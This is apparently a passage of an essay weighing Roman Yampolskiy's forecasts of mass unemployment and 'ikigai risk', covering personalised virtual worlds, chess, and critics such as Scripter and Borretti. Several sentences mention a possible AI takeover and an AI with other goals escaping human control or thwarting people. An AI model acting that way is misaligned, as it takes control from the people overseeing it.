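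The investor Vinod Khosla's view is closer to Yampolskiy's qualified claim. He told Fortune (2026) that from about 2030 AI would be capable of doing 80% of all jobs. That prediction is about capability and doesn't cover how many people would lose their jobs.

Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, went nearly as far as Yampolskiy in November 2026, when he told the nonprofit Palisade Research it was very likely that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". He expects people to lose their current jobs, move briefly into new occupations, and then depend on the state for good. Lin addresses the historical objection better than Yampolskiy does with "no plan B", because he allows for new jobs and explains why they would not last. He also puts the chance of an AI takeover below 50%, so he can see permanent unemployment as likely, whereas Yampolskiy doubts that people would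 keep control long enough for that to happen.

Wilkins objected that Lin had money at stake. Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public, it pays employees partly in stock, and investors will pay more for a company whose product seems able to replace everyone. This is a fair reason not to treat Lin's confidence as independent evidence, but it doesn't show that his reasoning is wrong. The objection applies less to Yampolskiy. He writes books about the dangers of AI and gains attention from alarming forecasts, but he wants the companies that would profit from this forecast to stop building general systems.

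## Whether people would lose their sense of purpose

Yampolskiy thinks many people would lose their sense of purpose if machines took over nearly all paid work. He thinks this would happen even if people stayed alive and in charge, and governments taxed the machines to give everyone a comfortable income.

### Ziesche's part in the idea

Yampolskiy developed the idea of ikigai risk with Soenke Ziesche, a computer scientist who has spent more than twenty years in humanitarian work for the United Nations. Their 2020 paper, *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, used "i-risk" for undesirable scenarios in which humans, and potentially other minds, cannot pursue their individual ikigai.

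Ziesche seems to have coined the term himself, since he says "I came up with the term i-risk" in the Ikigai Podcast's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*. He knew the word *ikigai* from his Japanese wife, and he identified the risk through time-use research, which measures how people spend their days. It divides the day into necessary time for looking after oneself, contracted time for work or study, committed time for family and home, and free time for whatever remains. Someone who needs ten hours for sleep, meals and washing, works for eight and spends three on the household has three hours free. If machines took over the job and the housework, that person would have fourteen. Ziesche worried that the activities filling those eleven extra hours would have included the things people live for.

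### What counts as ikigai

Ziesche and Yampolskiy set out the theory most fully in *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, written shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. They borrow a distinction from a 1966 Japanese book between *ikigai kan*, the feeling that life is worth living, and *ikigai taishō*, whatever produces that feeling. For a keen gardener, the gardening is ikigai taishō and the satisfaction is ikigai kan. In their theory, AI threatens ikigai kan by taking over the activities that produce it.

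They sort these activities into five types, using a classification by Nicholas Kemp, host of the Ikigai Podcast, and suggest a virtual substitute for each.

| Type | Meaning | Proposed virtual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| *Yarigai* | Things worth doing, such as a walk or caring for a pet | A forest where the walker can hear bats; an invented animal to look after |
| *Asobigai* | Play, including time with other people | Conversation with characters matched to the person's knowledge and mood |
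| *Hatarakigai* | Work worth doing | Doctors treat simulated patients |
| *Manabigai* | Learning | A new language that AI invents for the learner |
| *Oshiegai* | Teaching | Simulated students |

AI can end the jobs that involve an activity, and it can also spoil the activity for people who continue it by choice. An illustrator who loses her job can still draw in the evenings, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect her to find it frustrating when a machine draws far better in far less time. They had no figures for how many people this had happened to. They suggested tracking suicide rates, drug addiction and the number of *hikikomori* (people who withdraw from social life), although all of these can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

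In interviews Yampolskiy describes ikigai much more narrowly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said it was something that makes you money, that you are good at and that society says it needs. On Triggernometry he said it meant getting paid for doing what you like. Both versions resemble a diagram popular in Western self-help books, in which ikigai lies where four circles overlap, one of which is what you can be paid for. In their paper, he and Ziesche warn that Western accounts often misinterpret the concept, and only one of the paper's five types of ikigai is work.

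The difference matters to his argument because, if ikigai is a paid job by definition, people who lose paid work lose their ikigai, and the claim needs no evidence. On the paper's definition, losing jobs removes one type of activity and leaves more time for the other four. A footnote mentions people who have found their ikigai but are too busy with other obligations to pursue it. A warehouse packer who lives for his choir would be better off with an income and no night shifts. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, since he told Triggernometry that some jobs are so boring that nobody should be doing them.

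The paper also describes the Ikigai-9, a Japanese questionnaire in which people say whether they agree with nine statements, none of which mentions a job or pay. Six are about the person's own state of mind, such as "I am interested in many things." The other three are about having an impact on someone, contributing to someone or to society, and being needed. A grandmother who looks after her grandson every afternoon could agree with all nine.

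Retired people are a useful test, because most of them no longer work but still have an income. One of the studies that Ziesche and Yampolskiy cite followed older adults in Japan and examined how ikigai related to their later health and well-being. Many people of that age have stopped working, so having ikigai evidently doesn't require a job. The study is weaker evidence that ikigai causes good health, because healthy people may find it easier to keep doing what they love. Retirement is also easier to accept than the job loss Yampolskiy predicts. Unlike someone replaced at 40, someone who retires at 67 has a finished career to look back on and usually chose or at least expected the date.

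The grandmother keeps her sense of purpose only as long as her grandson needs her. If a machine could teach and comfort him better than she does, and never got tired, she might begin to doubt that she was contributing anything. So the loss of jobs alone is a weak reason to expect a loss of purpose. A stronger reason would be a machine that is also better than people at unpaid care and friendship, and such a machine is closer to superintelligence than to the drop-in employee.

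### A doctor with simulated patients

The paper's proposal for work is the hardest to carry out. For example, AI might diagnose and treat people so much better than a doctor does that no hospital would let her treat patients, even though she could still read medical journals.

Under the proposal, an AI system would first ask about her interests and recommend a virtual world that had satisfied similar people, much as a dating app suggests partners. She would then treat simulated patients while the system recorded her behavior and adjusted the world to suit her. If ordinary cases bored her, it might introduce patients with rarer diseases, and later creatures with a completely different biology. The patients would also thank her, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect the system to work out exactly how much appreciation satisfies her, making the feedback "much more rewarding than in the real world".

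The three statements about other people raise a problem. If her patients feel nothing, her belief that she is helping someone is false, however good it feels. If they feel something, the belief is true, but somebody has created sick people to give a doctor a purpose. Ziesche and Yampolskiy leave open whether digital minds can be sentient, but they say that sentient ones must not be harmed, which seems to rule out a simulated hospital whose patients really suffer.

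Learning an invented language doesn't have this problem, because the learner really does learn it. Play doesn't have it either. Virtual worlds therefore seem a decent substitute for learning and games but a poor one for work that helps people, which is the kind of work Yampolskiy most worries about losing.

Ziesche also suggested on the Ikigai Podcast that people might one day work as "ikigai designers", making activities for others as video game designers do now. That would be a real job with customers, but by Yampolskiy's reasoning AI would take it too, and in his paper with Ziesche, AI already does the designing.

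### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy first proposed personal virtual universes to solve a different problem. He wanted to know how to build an AI that does what humanity wants when people want incompatible things. He told Fridman that instead of looking for a compromise, he would give each person a separate universe, where they could set the room temperature, be a king or a slave, and invite friends to visit. An AI would then have to satisfy one person at a time, which he thinks is much easier than satisfying eight billion at once.

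He gave the example of two religions fighting over one holy site. The site can't be divided, but, he said, "If you can make two holy sites in virtual worlds, you solve the problem". A believer could reasonably reply that the copy is not the place where the miracle happened. Yampolskiy thinks this stops mattering once virtual reality is good enough, and asked Fridman what the difference is if you can't tell whether something is real. But people can care about a difference they can't perceive. The doctor would presumably care whether her patients had ever been ill, even if the simulation were perfect.

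When Fridman asked about life after work, Yampolskiy offered the same universes as "a glorified video game where you get to enjoy yourself" while someone else takes care of your needs. He and Ziesche have since argued in their mapping paper that governments should make personalised worlds a digital public good, available to everyone, because global inequality would otherwise determine who gets one. They also hope this would draw people away from addictive entertainment. In January 2026 they named the policy "unconditional basic meaning", which echoes the unconditional basic income that is supposed to replace wages.

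Another good reason for public provision is that a company running the virtual world in which someone had spent ten years building a medical practice could raise the price, fill the waiting room with advertisements or close the server. A government could do some of these things too, but voters would have more say over it than customers have over a company they can't leave.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect many readers to find all this dystopian, and they answer several objections. One is that their proposal amounts to wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly and skipping whatever the reward was for. They reply that people would still have to earn the feeling by carrying out the activity. This distinguishes a virtual hospital from a pleasure drug, but it does less to rule out flattery, because a doctor whose patients praise her for everything is carrying out the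 activity and learning nothing from the praise. Yampolskiy recognises the general danger, and told Fridman that people who start adjusting their own reward system "end up blissing out a little too much".

Their reply on addiction is less convincing. They say that activities which give ikigai, unlike addictions, do no harm. But people might still choose a virtual world that harmed them, even if it didn't count as ikigai. The paper itself warns that long hours in virtual reality could leave less time for exercise, sleep and decent food, and it recommends balancing online and offline life.

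They answer the complaint that nothing in a virtual world matters by citing the philosopher David Chalmers, who sees no good reason to think that life in virtual reality would lack meaning. The philosopher John Danaher also rejects the common assumption that a virtual life must be less meaningful, and is "cautiously optimistic". The optimists have a strong case for virtual worlds that contain other people. Two friends who build a city together in a game have really cooperated and helped each other. Someone who lives alone among characters designed to please him has a much weaker claim to a meaningful life. The personal universe is closer to this second case, although it allows visitors.

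The scheme also depends on an AI that keeps serving people faithfully. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that an AI with other goals might stop people from pursuing their ikigai. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can keep a superintelligence obedient, so his remedy for the loss of purpose is available mainly in the future he considers least likely.

### Fishing and chess

On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy raised and dismissed the objection that people without jobs could simply go fishing. "There's 8 billion people fishing in that lake right now," he said. "You're not going to fish."

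Taken literally, this is a poor argument. Suppose 100 people fish a lake every Saturday and Sunday because they work the rest of the week. If they stopped working and fished every day, the lake would also have 100 people on it on weekdays, but weekends would be no busier than before. Weekends would get busier only if people who don't fish now took it up, and most of them would probably prefer to do something else. The remark makes more sense as a point about scarcity. Free labour can't produce more natural lakes, so good places would stay limited however rich everyone became.

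A virtual universe solves that problem, since everyone can have a lake. This is one way to reconcile the joke with his more cheerful remarks, such as his comment to Hagens about people enjoying free labour. He was also comparing a world of free labour with extinction, which makes it look more enjoyable.

But scarcity was never his main argument. A private lake doesn't help an artist whose work can't compete with a machine's. He treats purpose as being useful to others when he warns about ikigai risk, but as having a good time when he describes the remedy. These views are consistent only if enjoyment can replace usefulness, and he doesn't argue that it can.

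Fridman objected that people still play chess against each other and hold tournaments, even though computers have been better than every human player for decades. He suggested that people could do the same with everything else and "let the AI focus on the productivity". Yampolskiy answered "It's an option" and moved on to his virtual universes without trying to explain why chess players had kept their sense of purpose.

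He could have said that chess was always a game. Nobody needed the winning move for anything, so players lost little when machines began to find better ones. But a cancer researcher wants patients to live, and if a machine will find the cure first, she can only do her experiments as a hobby. Chess is good evidence that people can keep enjoying an activity that machines do better, but much weaker evidence about activities that people value for their results.

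Foster, a former teacher, told Yampolskiy a story that falls between the two. He once kept a struggling pupil called Marcus in at lunch and made him sharpen pencils as a punishment. Marcus sharpened them all beautifully and was proud of them. It was one of the few times the boy had succeeded at a task, and Foster took this as a reason to fear the end of work. But Marcus wasn't paid, and a cheap machine could have sharpened the pencils. He needed something he could do well and an adult who noticed, and AGI wouldn't prevent either.

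### Whether life outside work would be enough

Several philosophers and economists think fears like Yampolskiy's are exaggerated. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) collects their arguments and then replies to them. Mark Coeckelbergh points out that if jobs were the only thing of value, we should encourage smoking, since illness creates jobs. Danaher argues that paid work is bad for people, partly because of its hierarchies and lack of freedom, and that they could do better things with their time. Daniel Susskind thinks work gives people meaning largely because they spend so much of their lives on it, and that they might find meaning in something else if they spent those hours on it.

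Scripter accepts that people could live meaningful lives without work. He replies that these arguments treat meaning as if anyone could find it anywhere, when it depends on people's society and their own past. In today's rich countries, a job is a sign of respectability and gives most people their chance to contribute to anything large. He quotes the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who says that people who lose their jobs for good come to see themselves as freeloaders. A generous income would not obviously change that.

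The second half of the reply is about personal history. Someone who has spent twenty years becoming a surgeon has built friendships, habits and ambitions around surgery. Gardening may be just as worthwhile in general, and she may come to love it, but it can't replace the meaning surgery gained for her over those twenty years. This supports Yampolskiy's worry about speed better than anything he says himself, because a fast change would affect more people who had already built their lives around their work.

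Scripter limits his argument to a transition period, when many people have lost their jobs and many others still have them. If one worker in ten is unemployed, each of them is surrounded by people with jobs and may feel like a failure. At Yampolskiy's 99% unemployment, there would be hardly anyone left to feel inferior to. The surgeon would still miss surgery, but would probably feel much less shame. The 10% unemployment that Yampolskiy set aside as merely "scary" could therefore be worse for the self-respect of each person affected.

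Some of Scripter's evidence comes from real unemployment. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton studied the rise in "deaths of despair" in the United States and concluded that the loss of jobs had destroyed a way of life, including marriages and communities. They thought despair came from those losses, "not just or even primarily the loss of money". This is serious evidence that a cheque wouldn't be enough, but it can't show what would happen if the cheque were large, because the workers they describe had also lost income. Churches, unions and families were declining at the same time, so the effect of losing work is hard to isolate.

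If Scripter is right, the damage should fade as a generation grows up never expecting to work. He grants Nick Bostrom's point that the harm may not apply to a world where nobody has had a job for a long time. In *We Won’t “Just Hang Out”*, the programmer Borretti (2026) expects the young to do worse. He made many of his friends by writing open-source software and by asking strangers in chatrooms for help when he couldn't install Linux. Today he would ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and never meet those strangers. He thinks he is relying on friendships he made before AI, which younger people won't have. He argues that they would also be dull company because they would have no skills or accomplishments to talk about.

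His first argument is the better one, and it applies beyond paid work, since nobody paid the strangers who helped him. People often become friends because one of them needs something, and AI makes that happen less. But people also meet in choirs and football teams, where they do things that a recording or a professional already does better. The argument about dullness assumes that people strive only when they have to, but marathon runners train for months to run a distance they could drive.
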